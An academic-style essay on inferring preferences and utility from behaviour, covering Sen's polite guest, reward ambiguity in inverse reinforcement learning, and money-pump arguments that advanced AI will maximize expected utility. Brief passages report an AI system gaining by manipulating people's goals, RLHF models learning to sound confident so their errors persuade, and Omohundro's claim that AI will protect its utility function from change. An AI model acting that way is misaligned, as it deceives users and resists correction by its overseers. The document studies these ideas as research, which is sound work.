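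A behaviorist could also treat a preference as a set of claims about what someone chooses in different contexts, so that a change of context causes a change of choice. Beck accepts that we can sometimes restate claims about preferences this way, but thinks we lose something when we do. He uses another of Guala's examples, in which two neighbors give no money to the Christmas fair. One hates fairs and would never give. The other expects nobody else to give, and regrets that the fair won't take place. A behaviorist can say that the second neighbor would give if he expected others to. A mentalist can also explain why his regret is evidence of this before anyone has seen him in that situation. If regretful people had given money in the past, the behaviorist could treat regret as a statistical sign that someone would give, but she could not explain why it was one.

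Vredenburgh defends a causal version of her view in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), using the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighborhoods. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays if the share of its neighbors from its own group meets a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell where the threshold is met. If the groups are about the same size and have the same threshold, the grid becomes segregated when the threshold is above one third and stays mixed when it is below. Lowering the threshold far enough would therefore prevent segregation, so on the account of causation she adopts, the animals' dispositions causally explain the pattern.

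The explanation is not circular, because a segregated grid is not the same as a disposition to move. It is also general. In a real neighborhood, some people might be hostile to the other group, while others might welcome a mixed neighborhood as long as they were not heavily outnumbered. If they would all move at the same point, the result is the same. But Vredenburgh grants that the behaviorist may have no good causal explanation of why one person chose a particular option. In such cases, she says, the person's reasons often explain the choice better, and they can also explain choices between new options.

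### Predictions from choices alone

A behaviorist can make many predictions without saying what causes people's choices. If Sam has always eaten avocado cream and refused wasabi, she can predict he will do so again. If she knows he believes what labels say, she can also predict what he will choose if someone switches the labels. She has seen how he responds to each food when he knows what it is, so his new belief only changes which of his past choices is relevant.

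The effect of a belief is harder to predict when nobody has observed its influence. Suppose Sam learns that his avocado cream contains milk. His past choices may fit either of two explanations, that he eats it only for the taste or that he eats it partly because he thinks it is vegan. The first suggests that he will keep eating it, and the second that he may stop. A behaviorist can say that there is a fact about what Sam is disposed to do, but to predict it she has to assume something about why he has been eating the cream or use other people's responses to similar news as a guide.

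Schelling's model has a similar limit. Vredenburgh considers an education program that encourages children to form positive associations with the other group. It might make some of them more willing to live in a mixed neighborhood and others less willing. We can use the model to work out what would happen at each new threshold, but not how the program would change anyone's threshold.

Past choices may also be a poor guide to a new kind of situation. Binmore, quoted by Lehtinen, says that about half of inexperienced players cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They may care about the other player's welfare, or they may be unconsciously following a social norm that suits repeated dealings. Binmore says that both explanations fit the data equally well, but that players' behavior changes markedly with experience. A utility function that is fitted to beginners' choices and includes concern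 for others will therefore fail to predict how the same people play later. Binmore finds the concern-for-others explanation easier to criticize, but Lehtinen points out that an unconscious norm is just as psychological a hypothesis. A behaviorist who used it to predict how beginners would play after more practice would be relying on an assumption about what produces their choices.

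## What behavior leaves open about an agent's utility

To assign an agent a utility function, we have to decide which of its options count as the same and how good it is at getting what it wants. Knowing what the agent would do in every situation, including ones that never come up, wouldn't settle these questions, because different answers lead to different utility functions that all fit its behavior.

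### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known example of the problem with options. In Dietrich and List's version, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Without the large apple, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, because he picks the medium apple over the small one the first time and reverses that the second time. His choices violate contraction consistency, the condition that someone who picks an option from a set still picks it when some of the other options are removed.

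At home the guest takes the largest apple he can, but in company he thinks taking the largest is rude. His choices become consistent if we describe each option by the size of the apple and by whether taking it would be rude. For example, we can give the apples utilities of 3, 2 and 1, from largest to smallest, and subtract 2 for taking the largest one available at someone else's table.

| | Large | Medium | Small | He takes |
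|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, three apples | 3 | 2 | 1 | Large |
| As a guest, three apples | 1 | 2 | 1 | Medium |
| As a guest, two apples | not on offer | 0 | 1 | Small |

The medium apple has a utility of 2 in one row and 0 in another because taking it is polite in the first and rude in the second. Thoma's conditions on describing options would require this distinction, since it affects what the agent chooses.

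Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, restore consistency differently. They add a list of choices that a norm forbids, and apply the person's ranking only to the options that remain. The norm forbids the large apple when there are three and the medium apple when there are two. A guest who always ranks bigger apples higher will then choose just as Sen's guest does. Politeness in this model limits what he may do, whereas in the first model it is part of what he wants. They allow any list of forbidden choices that leaves at least one option in every set, so a norm that forbade everything except what the guest took would fit any choices.

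He might also care only about his host's approval. Dietrich and List argue that there is still a fact about which explanation is right, and that wider evidence could help us find it. We could ask him, or leave him alone with the bowl. If he takes the large apple when nobody is watching, he probably wanted approval.

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about the acquaintance from the extra option, so having tea there is no longer the same prospect. We can recognize her choices as consistent only if we know what she learned. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

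### How finely to describe options

If we can redescribe options freely, we can excuse any choices. The philosopher John Broome made this point with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines in detail. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless we divide staying home into two options. He can then rank them in this order:

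1. Staying home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Going to Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that the same method works on any such cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can divide A into "A when the alternative is B", which goes at the top of the ranking, and "A when the alternative is C", which goes at the bottom. His example is Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because his feelings about each company depend on which other one is on offer. Herb seems irrational, but dividing the options this way makes his preferences transitive, just as it did Maurice's. If the method works for every pattern of preferences, then requiring transitivity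 doesn't exclude any of them.

The tests of revealed preference have the same problem. The customer who bought rice and beans at two sets of prices violated Samuelson's condition only because we counted each bundle as the same option on both days. If we had counted it as a different option each day, her purchases could not have conflicted.

Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Under either proposal, Maurice's preferences can count as rational if staying home really would be cowardly, but Herb's can't if the mere presence of a rival company is no reason to dislike Fiat. Both proposals require decision theory to call some preferences irrational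 in themselves, whereas many decision theorists follow Hume in holding that only combinations of preferences can be irrational.

It is also hard to say which differences justify a preference. Filipović imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to real ones. If that feeling is a good enough reason to distinguish two ways of staying home, Herb could say the same about his dislike of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer.

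Mamou also discusses a proposal by the philosopher James Dreier, who wanted to leave it to Maurice whether the distinction matters. On Dreier's view, Maurice is rational if he cares which option he turns down by staying home. To find out whether he cares, we can ask whether he would prefer staying home, when he could have gone to Rome, to going mountaineering. He could never face this choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning it down. So no behavior could reveal the answer. A mentalist can treat the answer as a fact about Maurice's attitudes, but a behaviorist who identifies preferences with possible choices cannot.

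Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong result. Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying home, and she likes Rome even more than the mountains. But going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. For her, Rome has to be divided into two options, so a question about two ways of staying home misses her reason. Dreier could ask about every such pair, but Mamou thinks this would be very demanding and still wouldn't explain which features matter to Mauricette. In his view, decision theory takes for granted a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent.

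### A utility function for every policy

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a construction of this kind to argue that nearly anything an AI system does can count as maximizing utility. It starts from a policy, a complete rule that specifies what the agent will do after every possible history. A history consists of everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy, we can define this function:

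U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent's total utility is the sum of U over all its actions. By following its policy, it gets 1 for each action, and no other behavior could get more, so it maximizes U.

Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches. Suppose that each second it can either twitch or stay still, and that a utility function gives 1 for each twitch and 0 for staying still. Over three seconds there are eight possible sequences of actions. Three twitches have a total utility of 3, and the other seven sequences have 2 or less, so the robot maximizes this function. A robot that never moved would maximize a different function, which gives 1 for staying still and 0 for twitching.

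The construction proves that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. So if all we know about an agent is that it maximizes some such function, we can't rule out any behavior. But the construction does not show that all behavior fits any particular utility function, or that the robot wants to twitch.

Suppose the battery in Shah's robot will run out in three seconds, and the robot could spend one second plugging itself in. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible over ten seconds would plug itself in and then twitch nine times. Shah's robot twitches three times and stops. It still gets the maximum utility of 10, because once the battery is dead it can only do nothing, and doing nothing then counts as following its policy. If it had plugged itself in, it would have gotten 0 for the first second and at most 9 in total.

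We also need to know the whole policy before we can write down U, so U gives us no new predictions. U has an entry for every history and action, so it is no shorter than the policy, and by Dennett's standard it reveals no pattern beyond the one already in the policy.

The construction works because every action after every history counts as a separate option, like each of Maurice's ways of staying home. We can block it by restricting what utility depends on. If only the final state of the world matters, a twitch has value only through its effects. As with Afriat's theorem, we also have to exclude functions that give everything the same utility. For example, if we require that more stored energy is better, a robot that could have stayed still but drains its battery by twitching is not maximizing utility. Requiring the utility function to be simple would exclude many complicated policies, but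 not constant twitching, because "1 for each twitch" is about as simple as a utility function can be.

Restricting utility to final states also excludes reasonable preferences. Someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what she said earlier as well as how things turn out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that a function that rewards an agent only for its current state and action cannot easily express this wish unless the description of the state includes the relevant past. We therefore have to decide how much of the past to include. People disagree about which restrictions are reasonable for an advanced AI system, and a complete record of its behavior would not settle the disagreement.

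### Inferring rewards

The second problem remains even if everyone agrees on how to describe the options. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to act so that it gets more of them. A reward function specifies the reward for each action in each state, and the total over time plays the role of utility. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it.

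In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects their method with economists' models of choice, quotes two reasons they gave for doing this, which were to model how people and animals learn and to build programs that succeed at a task. For building programs, inferring a reward function can be better than copying the demonstrator because the function is often a much shorter description of the behavior and can guide the program in new situations. For example, a self-driving car can use rewards inferred from skilled drivers to handle unfamiliar roads.

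Even if an agent is perfectly rational, its behavior leaves its rewards ambiguous. Suppose a delivery robot always drives from a depot through a yard to a customer. One reward function gives it 10 for reaching the customer. Another gives it 6 for entering the yard and 4 for reaching the customer, and takes away 6 if it goes back from the yard to the depot. Both subtract 1 for every move. Any trip that reaches the customer has the same total under both functions, so the robot will drive straight there in either case.

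In general, we can assign any number Φ to each state and change the reward r for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 6 for the yard and 0 elsewhere. If the agent discounts future rewards, we also multiply Φ(s′) by the discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a proof that an expert's behavior determines the reward function only up to this kind of change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the rewards can also differ in situations the expert never reaches.

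Observing the robot in another environment can help. Suppose a direct road opens from the depot to the customer. With the first reward function, the robot gets 9 by taking the road and 8 by going through the yard, so it takes the road. With the second, it gets only 3 by taking the road, so it keeps driving through the yard. Its choice of route would therefore tell us which function is wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the observed environments differ in the right way, an inferred reward function will carry over to new ones even when the original cannot be fully recovered.

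Researchers can also narrow the possibilities by making assumptions about the rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes they have some mathematical structure, such as sparsity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies several interacting agents and aims to recover rewards that would lead to approximately the same strategic behavior, rather than the exact rewards. It finds that observing a single pair of strategies may not be enough even for that. All of this work assumes the agents are at least approximately good at pursuing their rewards.

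### The same behavior with opposite rewards

People often are not. The most common way to allow for mistakes is a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c depends on its expected utility:

P(c) is proportional to exp(β × EU(c))

If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β increases she chooses the best option more reliably. With β = 1, she chooses an option with utility 2 over one with utility 1 about 73% of the time. This works well for random slips but badly for repeated mistakes. If a chess beginner falls into the same trap every game, the model implies that he probably prefers being trapped.

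In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could infer if we did not know how rational a person was. They explain her behavior with a reward function R and a planner p, a function that turns rewards into a policy and includes all her skills and biases. An observer who knows the policy has to find the pair of p and R that produced it.

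Sam, who once mistook wasabi for avocado cream, now knows what is in each bowl and always eats the avocado cream. At least three pairs explain this:

| How Sam chooses | Reward for avocado cream | Reward for wasabi |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 |
| Takes the avocado cream whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

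Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always return the same policy, as in the bottom row. If a planner and a reward function fit the behavior, the behavior also fits a pair in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back. They construct another pair whose reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This is Shah's function, except that it depends on the current state instead of the whole history.

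Watching Sam in more situations would not help the way it did with the delivery robot, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. If we serve him wasabi and he pushes it away, that fits both the first row and the second, since an anti-rational Sam would push away something he wants.

The three rows imply different choices for someone trying to help Sam, so they differ in more than words, though a behaviorist could deny this because they imply the same choices for Sam himself. A helper who relied on the second row would serve him wasabi. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show how serious such a mistake could be. The helper's regret is the amount of reward it fails to obtain for the person. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least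 half the largest regret that any policy could have. Without assumptions about the person's planner, her behavior can't rule this function out.

### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and the idea that Sam always does the opposite of what he wants may seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and rewards pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a correct pair needs little extra code to produce the policy too, since it only has to apply the planner to the rewards. So no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

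Pairs like the one in the bottom row come very close to this minimum, because it takes only a few more instructions to turn a program for the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero. The reversed pair is almost exactly as simple as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs. So we can't distinguish Sam's rewards from their opposite by preferring simpler pairs. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair had the shortest program.

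Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation of a person is much more complicated than these degenerate ones. To describe her planner, we would have to specify all her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When researchers asked which answers to Allais's gambles were rational, people gave different replies, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

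Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would still allow a pair in which Sam ignores his rewards in half of all situations and receives a reward for whatever he does in the other half.

Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Philosophers make a similar assumption when they recommend interpreting people charitably, as Dietrich and List do when they reject the idea that Sen's guest is irrational. Our assumption that Sam doesn't systematically defeat his own aims did not come from watching him eat.

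### AI systems trained on people's choices

Developers use similar methods to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to those people's choices, then train the model to produce answers with high rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this usually involves treating people as noisily rational.

Suppose the people comparing answers tend to choose the more confident one. They may like confidence, or they may want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. The fitted reward function would be the same in both cases, and a model trained on it would learn to sound confident. That would satisfy people who like confidence, but it would make the model's mistakes more convincing to people who want accuracy.

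Inferring what people want from their choices is harder still when an AI system can influence those choices. If someone buys a product because of a manipulative ad, a system that assumes she is rational will infer that she wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a system that thinks this inference is probably wrong may gain by manipulating her, if doing so would replace her goals with ones that are much easier to satisfy.

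Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people are "resource rational", meaning that they make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Acting out of habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. This assumption can explain a beginner's mistakes at chess without supposing that he wants to lose, and it makes an anti-rational Sam implausible, because finding the worst option takes as much work as finding the best. They say it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem where simplicity does not. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. Resource rationality is also itself an assumption about how people think, so it does not show that behavior alone is enough to determine what someone wants.

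Even a correct model of people's mistakes would not solve every problem with inferring utility from their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which sometimes leave two options unranked. For example, someone might have to choose between living at severe risk of poverty in a democracy and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Whichever she chooses, a utility function fitted to her choice will rank the two options, even if she never ranked them herself.

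They suggest modeling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health or honesty, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. They also want developers to train AI systems to meet standards appropriate to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and not simply to satisfy preferences. Someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and people can make systematic mistakes about that too.

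### What more behavioral data could settle

More data can help us choose between explanations once we have limited which ones to consider. We can distinguish a wish for approval from a stricter rule of politeness by leaving the guest alone with the apples, provided that we count a large apple as the same kind of option in both situations. If every apple on every evening is a separate option, his earlier choices aren't evidence about later ones, so watching him for longer won't help us choose between the explanations.

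The same is true of competence. We could offer a chess player $1,000 for each win and study her mistakes. If we assume that she wants the money, we can learn about her planner from her losses. We could then use what we learned to interpret games in which we don't know what she is trying to do. But the first step depends on the assumption about money, because an anti-rational player who wanted to avoid being paid could have played the same games.

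Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions could help show what it wants when its choices do not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. She calls his bet instead of folding. She might want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

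If Alice is a computer program, we can read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. Both call in this case, but the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. We still have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. In a human brain, or a program whose variables have no names, we would first have to find out what the internal states represent.

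## The argument that AI which avoids sure losses will maximize expected utility

Some writers on AI think we can predict something about how very capable systems will choose, even before those systems exist. They argue that a system whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory would accept trades that are certain to leave it worse off, and that a very capable system would not make such mistakes. They conclude that a very capable system would choose as if it maximized expected utility, whatever it wanted.

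In a 2007 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the assumption that an agent has no weaknesses of this kind. His better-known 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, applies the idea to AI systems that can modify themselves. Shah (2018) points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that Omohundro starts by defining an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Omohundro then argues that the system will turn these goals into a utility function, maximize that function and protect it from changes. So he begins with the mentalist reading, since the system already has goals that lead it to write the function, and ends with the explicit-representation reading.

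The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in two essays, *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent* in 2015 and *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* in 2019. "Coherent" here means satisfying the axioms. In the first essay, he claims only that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, which is more modest than Omohundro's claim. If people could see that a much smarter system was losing resources through an inconsistency, the system could presumably see it too, so we should not expect to find such inconsistencies. This claim is about behavior, so an as-if model is enough to state it.

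### A penny at a time

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It would pay a penny to swap any of these items for the one it prefers. It starts with an apple and ten pennies, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | The agent now has | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 10 |
| A banana for the apple and a penny | Banana | 9 |
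| A carrot for the banana and a penny | Carrot | 8 |
| An apple for the carrot and a penny | Apple | 7 |

The agent has paid three pennies to get an apple back, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. It would not work on an agent with transitive preferences, which would stop trading once it had the item it ranked highest.

This simple version also fails against an agent that looks ahead. If the agent knew that exactly these three offers were coming, it would foresee that accepting the carrot would lead it to end up with an apple and seven pennies. It would rather have a banana and nine pennies, so it would stop after the first trade. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents that plan.

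A similar series of trades can produce a sure loss for someone who violates independence. Suppose one of Allais's choosers, who prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, would also take $2,400 for certain over a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. She has a ticket that pays $2,400 if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 34 or lower, and she pays a trader a penny to exchange it for one that pays $2,500 if the number is 33 or lower. The trader then tells her whether the number is above 34. If it is, she wins nothing and has lost a penny. If it isn't, she has a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and she pays another penny to exchange it for a certain $2,400. Either way, she ends up with less than if she had kept her first ticket.

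### Bales's three premises

Bales divides the argument into three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms would accept some series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that these systems behave as if they maximize expected utility helps us make useful predictions about what they will do.

The first two premises, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. The argument includes the third because this conclusion would be of little use if we could infer nothing from it about what the systems will do. Bales rejects all three premises, but he thinks weaker versions may be true.

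He defines preferences as dispositions to choose so that he can predict what AI systems will do without first deciding whether a machine can have mental states. The definition also lets him apply the theorem directly to an agent's choices, which money pumps exploit. If preferences were inner states, he would need another premise to connect them with what the system does.

### Violations that cause no sure loss

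The first premise fails most clearly for continuity. Suppose an AI system that manages a factory would rather save $1,000 than spend it if nobody dies either way, but would accept no risk of a worker's death, however small, to save the money. This violates continuity, because the system ranks no gamble between saving the money with nobody dying and a worker's death as exactly equal to spending the money with nobody dying.

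Bales describes the closest thing to a money pump for such an agent. The agent would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of a death, and the same price to remove a risk of 1%, 0.01%, or one in a trillion. It gets something for its penny each time, even as the benefit shrinks toward nothing, so this is not a sure loss. Bales calls the agent "quasi-exploited".

Bales doubts that the argument can be saved by claiming that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation too. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering might reasonably pay a fixed price to reduce the chance of it. It wouldn't be easy to cheat, either. If a stranger promised it something infinitely valuable for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether another use of the £100 offered a better chance. Bales finds it more promising to assume continuity because it simplifies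 the model, and to remember that it is only an assumption. Mathematicians also have models that don't require continuity, but these exclude less behavior.

Completeness is more controversial. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI had cited for years do not exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to utility functions and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents would accept bets that lose money for certain, but they restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity in his 2007 derivation.

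Money pumps link violating the axioms to losses, but only with extra assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

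Suppose she has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers her the album for both. She might accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The trader then offers to swap the egg back for the album. If she accepts again, she has lost a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't force her to accept either offer. Thornley points out that she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone. This rule doesn't make her act against her preferences, because she has none between the egg and the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can look ahead, the rule protects her from every money pump for completeness.

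If Thornley is right, more than one axiom loses support. Some of the most careful arguments for the other axioms, in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, because he wants to model how AI systems behave, whereas Thornley asks whether they will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales does not develop the point, but the two readings of preference lead to different conclusions about whether the money pump works.

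On the mentalist reading, the owner of the egg can lack a preference between it and the album, whatever she chooses. She violates completeness, avoids every sure loss and does not maximize expected utility, so she is a counterexample to the first premise. On the behaviorist reading, any lack of preference has to show up in her choices. If we call her indifferent whenever she might take either option, her preferences are complete but not transitive, like those of the person choosing between a mug and a pen. She is indifferent between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, but she strictly prefers having the dollar.

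Her rule also makes it unclear what her dispositions are, because whether she would exchange the album for the egg depends on what she has already turned down. A behaviorist could treat "the egg, after giving up the egg and a dollar" as a separate option, just as we separated Maurice's two ways of staying home. Her choices would then fit a utility function, but the function would be somewhat less useful.

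Suppose two copies of an AI system have her preferences and follow her rule. The first trades the egg and a dollar for the album, then refuses to trade the album for the egg. The second starts with only the egg and refuses to trade it for the album. Neither suffers a sure loss. But the first copy's choices maximize utility only if the album has at least as much utility as the egg and a dollar together, and the second copy's only if the egg alone has at least as much as the album. If a dollar always adds utility, no utility function of the goods alone fits both copies. A function that also depends on past offers can fit both, but it helps little in predicting what a third copy will do, so defending the first premise in this way weakens the third premise.

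### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The case for the second premise is that developers put enormous effort into making AI systems competent. They keep and improve the most capable systems, and they increasingly use AI to build better AI. Since paying three pennies for one's own apple is incompetent, this effort should make such behavior rarer.

Bales accepts that exploitable behavior may become rarer but doubts that it will disappear. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the hiring committee's. Democracies compete with other countries, and their policies can return to where they started as one government replaces another. These institutions have survived, so being exploitable must do them little harm or bring advantages that outweigh the harm.

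Greater intelligence may make consistency harder. Psychologists have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because people notice more about their options and care about more of what they notice, so their preferences have more ways to conflict.

An agent also gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody offers. To run the fruit pump, a trader would have to know about the agent's cycle, want to use it and have fruit to sell. Even perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't protect an AI system from someone who gets its money by lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market. But developers may run many copies of one system, and a trader who found a cycle in one copy could then use it against all of them. Bales adds that an adversary might get a system's source code, which could also make this kind of exploitation easier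 than it is with people.

Making a system consistent takes effort that developers could instead put into teaching it about the stock market. Maximizing expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the system distinguishes enough possible states of the world. Some researchers argue that such a system therefore cannot even behave as if it maximizes expected utility, because always behaving that way would require solving the intractable problem somehow. Bales replies that a system could use a coarser description of the world or maximize only approximately.

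A less obvious problem arises if an AI system with inconsistent preferences helps to build its successor. Suppose the fruit trader designs a successor with transitive preferences that still prefers bananas to apples and carrots to bananas. The successor must then prefer carrots to apples, so it would pay to exchange an apple for a carrot. The trader prefers apples to carrots, so from its point of view the successor would be paying to make things worse.

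Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to sure losses probably outweigh the benefits. He thinks it more plausible that development will push AI systems toward behaving like expected utility maximizers, especially in situations that resemble their training or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how close to maximizing they will get.

### From a norm to a forecast

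Philosophers originally used money pumps to argue that violating the axioms is irrational. That can be true even if everybody violates them, so it doesn't show that anyone will obey them. Many people make Allais's choices, which violate independence, and some keep to them after hearing the case for that axiom. To predict that AI systems will obey the axioms, we need to know what would make them do so.

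In 2016 the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that the mentalist reading of decision theory is better for describing and explaining behavior, but that we need the behaviorist reading when the theory is normative. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximizes the expectation of the utility function that the theorem derives from them, and someone whose preferences violate the axioms has no such function to maximize. So on this reading "maximize expected utility" can only mean "keep your preferences consistent", and we can give this advice without knowing anything about a person's mind beyond her preferences. The behaviorist reading is less suited to explanation, since a summary of someone's choices can't cause them.

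A forecast about AI is descriptive, so by Okasha's standard it should use the mentalist reading. Bales uses the behaviorist one, which works as long as he only predicts that a system's choices will have a certain structure. But the case for his second premise is that training, selection and competition will remove exploitable behavior, and how far they do so depends on what causes that behavior. If a system's choices all come from a single ranking, correcting one mistake may correct many others. If it has learned a separate response to each situation, like the lookup table that copied Eve, developers might have to remove each inconsistency separately.

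Using the argument to predict how AI will behave, rather than to say how a rational agent should behave, also affects the first premise. Arguments about rationality can assume an agent that knows which trades are coming and reasons perfectly about them, because its losses then show a fault in its preferences. A real AI system may not know as much or reason as well. Bales acknowledges that results about rational agents may therefore not carry over to AI, although he thinks many of them probably do.

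### What the conclusion would tell us

A system that has just lost three pennies to the fruit trader can still count as maximizing expected utility. We only have to say that it valued a banana more than an apple at the first offer, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. Bales uses this example to show that the third premise is false as it stands. As with Shah's twitching robot, we can choose the utility function after seeing the behavior. We could also adjust the probabilities, for example by supposing the system thought each new item might have a dollar hidden inside.

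Bales suggests two ways to narrow down an AI system's possible utility functions. If future systems descend from current ones, experiments on current training methods may indicate what they will want. One might also argue, more abstractly, that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions, perhaps because these are easier to compute with. Either way, we have to know something about a system's goals before the expected utility model is useful, which makes the original argument much less appealing. Bales wonders whether this knowledge might be more informative than the model, and recommends using the model alongside others, including game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

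Shah makes an exception for systems that explicitly represent a utility function and maximize its expectation. He would expect most of them to be goal-directed, meaning roughly that they reliably steer toward certain outcomes across varied circumstances. He reasons that a system can only store a relatively simple function, and that simple functions are especially likely to produce such behavior. The argument from exploitation can't establish that a system works this way. At most it shows that the system's choices fit a utility function, as do the choices of an agent that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet.

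### Coherence as a pressure

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) describes one such connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agrees that any behavior could maximize some utility function, so coherence doesn't rule out any behavior. But it could still make some kinds of behavior much more likely than others.

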